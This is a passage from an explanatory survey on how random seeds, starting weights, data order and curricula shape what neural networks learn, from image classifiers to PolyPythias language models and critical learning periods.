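For Adam, the batch size affects the clock only by changing the number of steps. With batches of 16, the clock reached 750 and the spread was 1.6 points. With batches of 128, the clock reached 94 and the spread was 4.3 points, and with batches of 256, the clock reached 47 and the spread was 5.3 points.

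Das and colleagues also measured the effect of scale during training by fitting a line to validation accuracy across the 25 scales at each epoch. For plain SGD the slope stayed near 0.1, or roughly ten percentage points of accuracy per unit of scale. For the adaptive methods it fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of that. When they plotted the slopes against the clocks instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided. They present the clocks as a way to organise the results, and prove the underlying statements only for linear networks.

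Readings on these clocks probably don't carry over to other kinds of network. Jesus and colleagues could still see the stamped letter "a" after 1,000 epochs, when the SGD clock would have read about 90 by the same arithmetic. Their plain network had two hidden layers, and they looked for a trace in individual weights instead of an effect on accuracy. The clock also leaves out the size of the gradients, which can become very small once a network fits its data. In a narrower network, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the letter did fade. It changed most when training broke down and the loss rose sharply, so losing the trace of the starting weights isn't necessarily a sign of successful learning.

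### What a standard recipe leaves behind

Few people would train a ResNet the way the main experiment did, so Das and colleagues repeated the comparison with well-tuned SGD. They trained for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, and random crops and reflections of the images. With batches of 128, the networks averaged 94.2% on the test images from both the smallest and the largest scale, so the measured memory was zero. The comparison used only those two scales, with ten seeds each, but a gap anywhere near the earlier 26 points would have shown.

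They conclude that the regularisers that make a network generalise well also erase the influence of its starting weights. If so, engineers who train this way would gain little from designing starting weights to improve final accuracy, though they still matter for whether training works at all. With batches of 16, for instance, the same recipe came close to diverging in the first epoch for some seeds, and those networks never fully recovered.

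The paper's own data support this conclusion only up to a point. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.001 gave test accuracies of 90.4% to 90.8% across the scales of the starting weights. A decay of 0.01 gave 88.1% to 88.9%. The networks retained almost no memory of their starting weights at either setting, so the extra decay only lowered accuracy.

All of this evidence comes from one family of image classifiers on one data set, CIFAR-10, and it concerns only scale. Das and colleagues didn't vary the distribution of the biases or give different layers different scales, and they say that the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models is an important case still to be tested. Weight decay may work especially well on normalised layers, because shrinking their weights speeds up learning without directly changing what the network computes.

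### An equilibrium that doesn't depend on the start

Li and colleagues had already studied this combination of normalisation and weight decay. Gradient noise makes the weight vector of a normalised layer longer, and weight decay makes it shorter. Eventually the two effects balance, and the weights turn at a steady speed set by the amount of noise and the product ηλ, which Li and colleagues call the intrinsic learning rate.

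If the noise level is roughly constant, the contribution of the starting length fades as e^(−4ηλt) after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, about 2% of the contribution remains after 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps. The contribution grows with the fourth power of the starting length, so making the starting weights 25 times as large makes it about 390,000 times as large. Because it fades exponentially, this larger contribution needs only about 64,000 extra steps to shrink to the same level.

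The number of steps times ηλ equals λΣη, the weight-decay clock. Li and colleagues expected the starting weights to stop mattering once this clock reaches order one. The later experimental results roughly match this, since most of the spread disappeared as the clock went from 0.94 to 4.7.

The Fast Equilibrium Conjecture covers networks' outputs as well as the length of their weights. Suppose many networks start from weights drawn from one distribution and many others from a second distribution, and all train with the same constant learning rate η and weight decay λ. The conjecture is that after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), both groups will give each possible answer to any given input with about the same frequency. Older theory for this kind of random process gives an upper bound on the number of steps that grows exponentially as the learning rate shrinks, far beyond any normal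 training budget. The conjecture excludes pathological starting weights, such as those that leave all of a network's neurons inactive.

To test it, Li and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules. The first held the learning rate and weight decay constant, the second began with four times the learning rate and halved it twice, and the third did the same with the weight decay. From epoch 81 on, the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, was the same in all three, and the average training and test errors became almost identical. For each test image, they also compared how often networks from different schedules gave each answer. The measured differences kept shrinking as they included more runs, as expected if the true differences were close to zero.

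The same pattern appeared in larger networks. Five classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs under different random schedules, then switched to the same settings. They reached similar accuracies and weight lengths, and after a final cut in the learning rate, all classified about 95% of the test images correctly. In another experiment, the time a network took to return to equilibrium after a disturbance was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

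The weights themselves don't reach such an equilibrium in a normal training run. When Li and colleagues averaged the weights of two networks from different points in one long run, test accuracy rose by about 2%. Earlier researchers had found no such benefit from averaging networks with different random starts. Li and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the weights SGD finds still depend heavily on its starting weights.

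Das and colleagues extend this picture to training without weight decay and to adaptive methods, and they directly measure how the starting weights affect accuracy. They compared average accuracies, not how often the networks gave each answer, so their work doesn't test the conjecture about individual answers.

### The same average from different networks

These results seem to conflict with the perturbation experiments described earlier. Adam largely erases the influence of the starting scale, yet Kwok and colleagues found that it makes two nearly identical copies of a network more likely to end in different basins. Weight decay may present the same conflict, but their paper contradicts itself about how it affects stability.

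The two groups measured different things. Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each scale, then compared the averages. Suppose that, at every scale, half the seeds lead to a rule that scores 90% and the other half to a rule that scores 80%. The average is then 85% at every scale, so the memory is zero, even though the seed determines which rule a network learns.

The two-weight model with a little weight decay has the same property. If both weights start positive, they end near (1, 1), whatever their initial sizes. If both start negative, they end near (−1, −1). Decay erases the initial sizes, while the initial signs still determine which solution the model reaches. These two solutions compute the same function, but the different solutions a large network can reach might not, as the copies of BERT showed.

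Networks can also be at equilibrium in the sense of Li and colleagues and still disagree with each other. If 70% of trained networks label an image "cat" and 30% label it "dog", whatever distribution their starting weights came from, the conjecture holds perfectly for that image. Yet two networks picked at random will disagree about it 42% of the time. The test on digits pooled hundreds of runs, so it can't show whether a particular set of starting weights affected the network trained from it.

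Adam can therefore bring networks from all scales to a similar accuracy and still amplify a tiny difference between two copies. It is an open question whether the networks that lose the most initialisation memory also agree more with one another. Das and colleagues report accuracies and weight lengths, but not how often two of their networks gave different answers to the same image.

### More data, more updates or more regularisation

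As training continues, a network may gain more distinct examples, more weight updates, or more accumulated regularisation, and these have different effects on how much the starting weights matter. People often assume that the starting weights matter less with more experience, without distinguishing between the three.

A new example can rule out solutions that earlier ones allowed. In linear regression, a second example was enough to bring two runs to the same weights, however different their starts. Das and colleagues used the same 40,000 images in every run, so they tested this only indirectly, by randomly cropping and reflecting the images. With these alterations, the spread under low-learning-rate SGD fell from 22.8 to 8.3 points with batches of 16, and from 26.5 to 18.9 with batches of 128. But altered copies are a weak substitute for new images, and they made the task harder to fit.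 With batches of 128, networks that started from the largest scale classified only 76.2% of their training images correctly by the end, so some of the remaining spread may reflect unfinished learning.

More updates on the same data do little by themselves to erase the starting weights. The 5,000-epoch runs went through the images almost 17 times as often as the standard runs and got nearly the same result. Extra updates help if each one also adds noise or decay, in which case the learning rate and batch size matter as much as the number of updates. Smaller batches give more updates per epoch and more noise in each update, so going from batches of 128 to batches of 16 over the same number of epochs advances the SGD clock 64 times as far.

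Regularisation can gradually remove the influence of the starting weights even where the data don't determine the answer. In the linear model, weight decay made two runs converge without a second example. It did so by favouring small weights, so the runs' agreement was not evidence that their shared answer on new inputs was right.

Training a network for longer on fresh data usually means more examples, more steps and more weight decay. If separate runs become more alike during training, we can't tell from that alone which of the three was responsible.

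## Do language models with different seeds become alike as they see more text?

A language model learns to predict the next token, and during pretraining it often sees most of its text only once, so it keeps getting new examples, unlike the image classifiers in the last section. In linear regression, each new example could remove some of the disagreement between two runs. If large networks behave the same way, language models with different seeds should become more alike as training continues.

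Testing this takes many runs that differ only in their seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides them by extending Pythia, a family of open language models, to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run trains on the Pile, a collection of English text with about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. The seed determines both the starting weights and how the documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences. The researchers saved every run at 154 points during training.

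Most runs of a given size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through the same stages at about the same time. Only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on a test. Both were 410M models whose loss spiked during training. Statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their scores dropped, but van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

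Failed runs can be more common than that. For *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a small GPT-2 model with an ordinary recipe. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, which means they were about as uncertain as if choosing among 19 or 20 equally likely tokens. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. One reason for the higher failure rate may be that Oskin used batches of 16 sequences, while van der Wal and colleagues used 1,024.

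### Four phases

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the PolyPythias models' predictions differed at each stage of training. They gave five runs of each model size the same held-out passages from the Pile, totaling 4,662 tokens. At each token, they calculated the KL divergence between different runs' probability distributions for the next token, then averaged over tokens and pairs of runs. This average went through four phases during training.

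| Training steps | Tokens seen by the end | Divergence between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 34 million | Almost no change | Give all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | 540 million | Falls sharply | Learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Rises sharply | Begin to use context |
| 2,000 to 128,000 | 270 billion | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models | Use context better |

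By step 256, the models had learned little more than token frequencies. These are the same for every seed, so the models agreed closely. Then they began to use the preceding words, and each model did so differently. Later, larger models grew more alike again faster than smaller ones did. The smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had been before training.

The last phase began when the models became better at using words from much earlier in a passage. Researchers associate this ability with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also make training more stable, but their only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time. The learning rate also stopped rising around step 2,000, and they warn that this schedule may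 have affected the phases.

A broadly similar pattern appeared when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The last two phases also appeared in a set of BERT models with different seeds, but their saved versions were too far apart in training to show the first two. One of the five 410M runs had a loss spike, so normal runs of that size may end up more alike than the average suggests.

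The models' answers to test questions didn't become more alike in the same way. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models still gave the same wrong default answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The slow convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found may consist largely of changes in probability too small to change a model's answer.

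### Improving while growing apart

The loss fell almost without interruption through all four phases, so the models were improving even while they were growing apart. This is possible because there are many ways to be partly right. Suppose that only three words can follow "The violinist tuned her", and two models predict them as follows:

| | violin | instrument | strings | KL divergence of the truth from the model |
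|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Both models, early | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.83 |
| Model A, later | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Model B, later | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.17 |

Early on, both models use only the words' general frequencies, so the divergence between them is zero. Later, both have learned that "violin" is the most likely word, but they make opposite errors about the other two. Each model is now much closer to the true probabilities, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.58.

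The loss limits how far apart the models can be. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence of the truth from a model is D, the model's probability for any event is off by at most √(D/2). Two models that each have a divergence of 0.17 can therefore differ by at most 59 percentage points on any event. If each reduces its divergence to 0.01, they can differ by at most 14. Models with equal losses can still differ unless they match the truth perfectly.

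One sign of such differences is that averaging the models' predictions improves them. The average of models A and B is 60%, 20% and 20%, only 0.09 from the truth. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this benefit in real language models with 300 million weights. Their losses varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.008, yet combining several models still improved predictions. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit, and data order gave slightly more.

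Fehlauer and colleagues found that, after training, models with different seeds made similar predictions for common tokens, but their predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had before training. The models also agreed more on function words, such as "the", "of" and "she", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are also more common, but an analysis that considered frequency and word type together supported both findings. Frequency probably matters because the training text contains few examples of any rare word, so it constrains the models' predictions less.

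### How far apart is 0.1 bits per byte?

A KL divergence is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide comparisons in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They calculated the probability each model gave to 10,000 passages from the Pile and used those probabilities to estimate the divergences. They left out the two 410M runs with loss spikes.

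| Models compared | Divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| 410M Pythia models with different seeds | About 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 (median) |
| Randomly paired models of different types | 2.2 (median) |

Changing the seed therefore made less difference than changing the size, and much less than changing the model family. It also made less difference than typical fine-tuning, but that comparison is rougher because the fine-tuned models came from other families.

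Kishino and colleagues also found that a model's predictions settle while its weights keep changing. Late in training, the squared distance between a model's current weights and its weights at an earlier step grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them. The divergence between its predictions at those two points grew much more slowly, roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps gave about ten times the squared distance but only about 1.6 times the divergence. They suggest that many later weight changes barely affect what the model computes, as when neurons swap places. If each run has nearly settled on its own predictions, further training may also do little to bring the predictions of different runs closer together.

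### Guessing which model wrote a text

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's seed has a detectable effect on the text it produces. They trained three models, each with a billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Each model then continued the openings of a million web pages. The researchers trained a classifier on these continuations to identify which model had produced a given text, then tested it on texts it hadn't seen. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

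They used two classifiers. One counted tokens and ignored their order, while the other was a pretrained language model that processed the whole text. They also ran the same test on models they had fine-tuned on a set of instructions and answers.

| Difference between the three models | Token counts only | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 38.0% | 39.9% |
| Starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
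| Order of the fine-tuning data | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Pretrained weights before identical fine-tuning | 38.4% | 40.8% |

The differences were small but consistent. By comparison, the whole-text classifier identified six public models from different developers with 85.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 16.7%. Counting tokens worked almost as well as processing the whole text, so the seed mainly affected how often the models used particular words. Data order affected those frequencies more than starting weights did. When Suzuki and colleagues varied only the order, the token-count classifier did about as well as when they varied both.

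The three models were otherwise hard to tell apart. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a passage, they scored 51.4%, 52.0% and 52.2%.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained models for longer and repeated the test at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Accuracy fell over that range, whether the models differed only in their starting weights or only in data order. The researchers conclude that models trained for long enough on the same data tend towards the same behaviour.

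This is the most direct evidence that the seed's influence fades in language models, but it doesn't show whether new text, extra updates or weight decay was responsible. The clocks that Das and colleagues proposed might help separate these causes, if they also work for language models.

### Preferences before training

The seed affects a transformer's predictions even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models random sequences of tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked as most likely. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so if all were equally likely to rank first, each would do so about 0.002% of the time. In a GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights, one token ranked first in 6.35% of the sequences. With another seed, a different token ranked first in 10.2%. The effect was much weaker in a small model of the Llama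 design, where the most frequent top token ranked first in less than 0.1% of sequences.

These figures measure how often a token has the highest probability, even by a tiny margin, so they are compatible with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that untrained models give all tokens similar probabilities.

The preference begins with the activation function. Take the rule from the first section, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and an average square of ½. The fraction of the squared output that comes from this average is

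(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

This part is the same for every input, so the activations for two unrelated inputs have an expected cosine similarity of 0.32, where 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way. The random weights that follow turn the shared part into a particular direction, which depends on the seed. An activation function that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically has an average output of zero, so it creates no such direction.

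Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained transformer, it roughly averages the activations of all the tokens so far, which keeps what the tokens have in common and cancels much of what differs between them. In Li, Tong and colleagues' simplified model, averaging over T tokens raises the similarity from 1/π to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The final layer compares the resulting direction with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the token whose vector fits best tends to be ranked most likely.

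### Matching a trained model to its starting weights

Li, Tong and colleagues also developed a test, SeedPrint, to find out whether a trace of this preference survives training. It compares two models in four steps:

1. Give both models the same random inputs.
2. Find the positions in the last hidden layer where both models have unusually high average activations.
3. At each of these positions, measure how strongly the two models' activations rise and fall together across the inputs.
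4. Check whether these correlations are higher than the same procedure finds in random numbers.

Researchers trained small 12-layer models from four seeds on the same data, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. All four trained models correlated with their own starting weights, and the probability of such high correlations arising by chance was below 0.3% for each. No model significantly matched the starting weights of a different seed, so a trace of each seed remained after identical training.

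The test also linked several models with 7 billion weights to Llama-2-7B, the pretrained model they came from, including CodeLlama, which had trained on another 500 billion tokens. But these models split off from Llama-2-7B after it had finished pretraining, so the result doesn't show that random starting weights remain detectable after 500 billion tokens. The direct tests of random starts stopped at about 10 billion tokens, where Suzuki and colleagues' longer experiment took its first measurement.

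### A detectable trace can be small

A statistical test can detect a very weak relationship if it has enough data. A correlation of 0.05 across 10,000 independent inputs is about five standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it accounts for only 0.25% of the variation. Li, Tong and colleagues describe the correlations between trained models and their starting weights as small, and these correlations overlapped with those for unrelated seeds. The researchers also measured them inside the network, on meaningless inputs, so the trace of the starting weights may have no noticeable effect on ordinary text.

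Small differences in word use can add up in the same way. Suppose a word makes up 1.0% of one model's output and 1.1% of another's. In a 500-word passage, it would appear on average 5 times in the first model's output and 5.5 times in the second's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a million words, the averages are 10,000 and 11,000, and the difference is about ten times the typical random variation in either count, which is enough to tell the models apart.

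A low classifier score doesn't prove that two models are nearly identical, because a better classifier might score higher. Kishino and colleagues' figure of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to 10 bits over a 100-character sentence. If the same figure held for text that the models produce, a sentence would typically be about 1,000 times as likely under the model that wrote it as under the other. Kishino and colleagues used smaller models than Suzuki and colleagues did, but the example illustrates how much more evidence the models' probabilities can contain than a classifier extracts from the text alone.

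### What the data leave in common

Shared training text also makes models more alike, and the similarity appears early. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 short prompts and recorded the 20 tokens that each considered most likely to come next. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, scored 0.48. Models with no known connection scored 0.22, and fine-tuned models scored 0.39 against their base models.

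The similarity between two Pythia models was already clear at step 1,000, before they could answer more than a few of the factual prompts. It also extended to models that other organisations had trained on the Pile, including one with a different kind of architecture.

Data order had no detectable effect on Wu and colleagues' score, but it did affect the word frequencies that Suzuki and colleagues measured. A list of 20 likely tokens is a coarse measure because it can stay the same while the probabilities of those tokens change. The data may largely determine which tokens are likely, and the seed may have more influence on their exact probabilities.

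### Larger models

Results so far give some reason to expect larger models to depend less on the seed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converged faster, but their largest had only 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues found that internal representations develop very similarly in models of different sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, but they covered the same limited range of sizes.

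Results for somewhat larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds on several tests for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights varied, though perplexity and HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies whether training on artificial sequences first improves a language model. At 3 billion weights, the effect on each category of downstream task had the same direction across all three seeds. This is evidence about the training method's benefit, and the individual models could still have given different answers.

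The same paper illustrates why such evidence is scarce. Its experiments with 3-billion-weight models used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, so the researchers repeated only one set-up and ran the others once. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model ten times in 2024, on 210 billion tokens each time, but did not release the models. For a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, a second run could cost as much as the first. Developers rarely publish a second run, so nobody outside these companies can measure how much the seed affects such a model.

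The trend in average divergence among small models might not continue at larger sizes, so it can't settle the question. Even if it does continue, an average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare situations. Models with different seeds could learn different rules, as in the clustered outcomes described earlier, and agree on almost every token but still behave differently where the rules conflict.

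## Does the order of experience leave a lasting mark?

Suzuki and colleagues found that random shuffling alone gives language models slightly different word frequencies. Shuffling still spreads every kind of example evenly over training, however. The order differs more when a network finishes learning one task before starting another, or trains only on easy examples at first. It is harder to tell whether these differences still matter after later training has covered all the tasks and examples.

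### Two updates in two orders

Order can matter because training calculates each gradient at the current weights, which the previous update has just changed. Take a single neuron with two inputs,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂),

which starts at w = (1, 0). Example A is the input (2, 1) with target 0, and example B is the input (1, 2) with target 3. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.2, one update is just enough to fit an example, provided the neuron is active on it.

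| Order | Weights after first update | Weights after second update | Final output on A | Final output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | (1.4, 0.8) | (−0.04, 0.08) | 0 | 0.12 |

When the neuron trains on B first, it learns to output 3 for B, and the update on A then reduces that output to 0.12. The damage is temporary. Ten more rounds of training on B and then A bring the output for B back to 2.97, while the output for A stays correct.

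When A comes first, the weighted sum for B becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The neuron now outputs zero on B, so the update on B does nothing. The network already fits A, so further training on the two examples will not change the weights. Depending on the order, the same starting weights and data produce a network that fits both examples or one that never learns B.

For small steps and smooth gradients, the gap between the two orders has a general form:

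(weights after A, then B) − (weights after B, then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Here g_A is the gradient on A at the starting weights, and H_A is the table of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) argues that shuffling makes such contributions point in inconsistent directions but doesn't remove them. But the formula covers only two updates, and further training can close the gap, as it does in linear regression.

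### Forgetting the earlier task

The loss of B after an update on A is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a network learned from old data. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) explains that networks are prone to this because they keep no copy of an example after updating their weights on it. If later batches contain nothing from the old task, their gradients carry no information about whether an update harms performance on that task.

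Forgetting can be severe, and how much a network forgets depends partly on the optimiser, as in the digit experiment by Pascanu and colleagues. But measuring forgetting reveals little about the lasting influence of early data. A network that learned A and then B will differ from one that learned B and then A simply because each is best at its most recent task. To test whether early experience affects how a network learns from later data, researchers need to give both networks the same final training.

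### The dispute over starting small

Elman argued that early data can determine whether a network learns a language at all. He trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". This kind of network takes in one word at a time, along with a copy of its previous hidden activations. To predict the right form of "see", it has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes "who chase dogs".

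The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. Elman repeated this with different starting weights, designs and training settings. He divided training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, starting with only simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points per phase until all were complex. This time the network learned the grammar and could handle new sentences.

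Those phases changed the content of the training data as well as its order, so he also trained a network on the full language throughout. In the first phase, he erased the network's memory of earlier words after every third or fourth word. He lengthened the interval between erasures in stages and finally stopped erasing the memory. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the final network performed as well as the one trained on staged sentences.

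In Elman's explanation, simple sentences, or short fragments of complex ones, teach the network basic categories such as noun, verb and plural, which rule out many false solutions to the full problem. He adds that later training has difficulty undoing what the network learned early, because the weights become harder to change. His neurons used the activation function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the neuron's weighted input sum, and backpropagation multiplies each weight change by the function's slope. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.0066 at z = 5. As training makes the weights and these sums larger, the same error can therefore produce a change nearly 38 times smaller.

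The same rigidity can make starting small harmful. In exclusive-or, the task Kolen and Pollack used, the answer is no when both inputs are on. Elman reports that if training leaves out that pattern until late, the network typically learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three patterns, and then can't correct itself when the fourth appears. Whether early data help or harm depends on whether they steer the network towards the right general rule.

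Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the benefit with a similar network and six versions of a similar grammar. Some versions were more like English because they restricted which nouns could go with which verbs. One group of networks trained for 26 epochs on a set in which 75% of the sentences were complex. The other group trained on three easier sets first and then on that one, also for 26 epochs in total. Rohde and Plaut ran each condition 20 times and analysed the best 16 runs.

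Starting with the full language gave better results overall, and starting small didn't do better in any of the six versions. The networks that began with complex sentences had clearly learned the grammar. In the version closest to Elman's, their average divergence from the correct probabilities was 0.024, compared with 2.6 before training. Rohde and Plaut left out the four worst runs in each condition, which may have hidden a difference in how often training failed, but Elman had claimed that training on the full language failed in every case, not just more often.

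Rohde and Plaut's most informative check used settings close to Elman's, including starting weights between −0.001 and 0.001 instead of between −1 and 1. The squared error was 0.088 for networks that started with the full language and 0.107 for those that started small. With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, networks trained on the full language had an error of 0.0042. Elman's network may therefore have failed because of how he trained it, but Rohde and Plaut changed several settings together, so the effect of the starting weights alone is unknown.

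They found that starting small helped in only one case, when every sentence was complex and the inserted clauses gave no clue about the rest of the sentence. There it reduced the divergence from 0.105 to 0.064. They consider this unlike natural language, where the inserted words usually carry some relevant information. They think recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without help, and that simplified input encourages representations that the network later has to rebuild. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, extended the conclusion to limited memory and reported that restricting either input or memory did more harm as the artificial languages became more like English.

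### Later curriculum results

Researchers now call a planned order of training data a curriculum. Results remain mixed, partly because they depend on when training stops. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) recounts Rohde and Plaut's suspicion that earlier studies had stopped training on complex sentences too soon. It also describes an opposite case from 2009, in which Bengio and colleagues first trained a language model only on text made up of the 5,000 most common words, then extended the vocabulary in steps. Random order gave a lower loss early on, but the curriculum gave a lower loss after enough updates.

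*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no consistent benefit from curricula for transformers trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters. In its own experiments, transformers learned language better when given a memory that favoured recent words. But this memory limit stayed the same throughout training, so the improvement doesn't support Elman's claim that a limit should come first and then disappear. People may still benefit from starting small. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) cites a 2001 study in which adults learned artificial languages better if they first received simplified input.

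Many curricula change how fast a network learns but not necessarily the solution it reaches. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* describes experiments on image classifiers in which convergence varied substantially with the curriculum. A difference in speed matters if training stops early, as it did for the deep linear networks in the second section, but its effect may disappear if training continues.

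LeDoux reports a far larger effect, on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 9,973, as hours do at 12. The training set contained 0.3% of the possible problems. A network trained with ordinary shuffling reached 0.30% accuracy on unseen problems after 5,000 epochs, while networks trained on the same examples in two fixed orders reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 epochs. The trained networks represented numbers as combinations of waves, and the main frequency matched the structure of the training order regardless of the random seed.

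This is a single-author preprint about an artificial task, and a carefully chosen order can carry information about the task. Training also repeated that order in every epoch. The experiment therefore shows that a constantly repeated order can determine what a network learns, but it doesn't test whether the effect of an early order survives later shuffling.

### Blurred images and critical periods

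Some animals need normal sensory input during a critical period early in life. Kittens with one eye covered during this period can have poor vision in that eye long after the cover comes off. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 pictures by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained networks on the blurred pictures for different numbers of epochs, then on the sharp pictures for another 160, so every network saw at least as many sharp pictures as one trained normally.

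Networks first trained on blurred pictures recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, their final accuracy was much lower, and they made up to three times as many errors as a normally trained network. To separate timing from length, the researchers also blurred the pictures for a fixed 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur reduced final accuracy most when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of fastest learning, and had little or no effect late in training. This second experiment is closer to a pure test of order because only the position of the blurred pictures changed.

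The critical period appeared even at a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer. This suggests that it isn't caused only by a falling learning rate, which could produce a similar pattern by making later updates too small to repair early damage. The critical period also appeared with Adam and became more pronounced in deeper networks. Stronger weight decay made it longer and less sharp. Achille and colleagues suggest that decay slows convergence and limits how far the upper layers can compensate, which encourages the lower layers to learn new features.

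Some early changes did no lasting damage. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures, or with the class labels swapped, soon recovered. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Blurred pictures let the network learn a partial solution based on coarse shapes, which can get in the way of a better one.

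Achille and colleagues followed this process with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The total over all weights is

tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability, over inputs x and answers y drawn from the network's own predictions. In normal training, it rose quickly at first and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve. The epochs with the highest Fisher information were roughly those in which blur did the most harm. Blurred pictures also moved the strongest connections from the middle layers to the top one. If the blur ended early, the network reorganised, but after a longer blur the strengths of the layers barely changed. These patterns fit the idea that the network had committed itself to a poor arrangement, but they don't prove that high Fisher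 information causes the sensitivity.

Other researchers had suggested that blurry early vision, which newborn babies have, might help. One hypothesis was that people treated for cataracts have trouble recognising faces because their vision was too sharp when they first began to see. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, re-examined the computer simulations behind this idea. The blurred start had looked useful because the networks were tested on pictures of several resolutions, which favours networks trained on several. Using the same network and data but a method better suited to the question, Katzhendler and Weinshall found no advantage in starting with blurred images.

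### Competition between pathways

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much of the same behaviour in networks simple enough to analyse. The effects depended on the network's depth and the structure of the data, and the researchers traced how the networks learned features to competition between sources of information. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes the process as winner-take-all. A temporary defect affects one half of the network, and the other half compensates.

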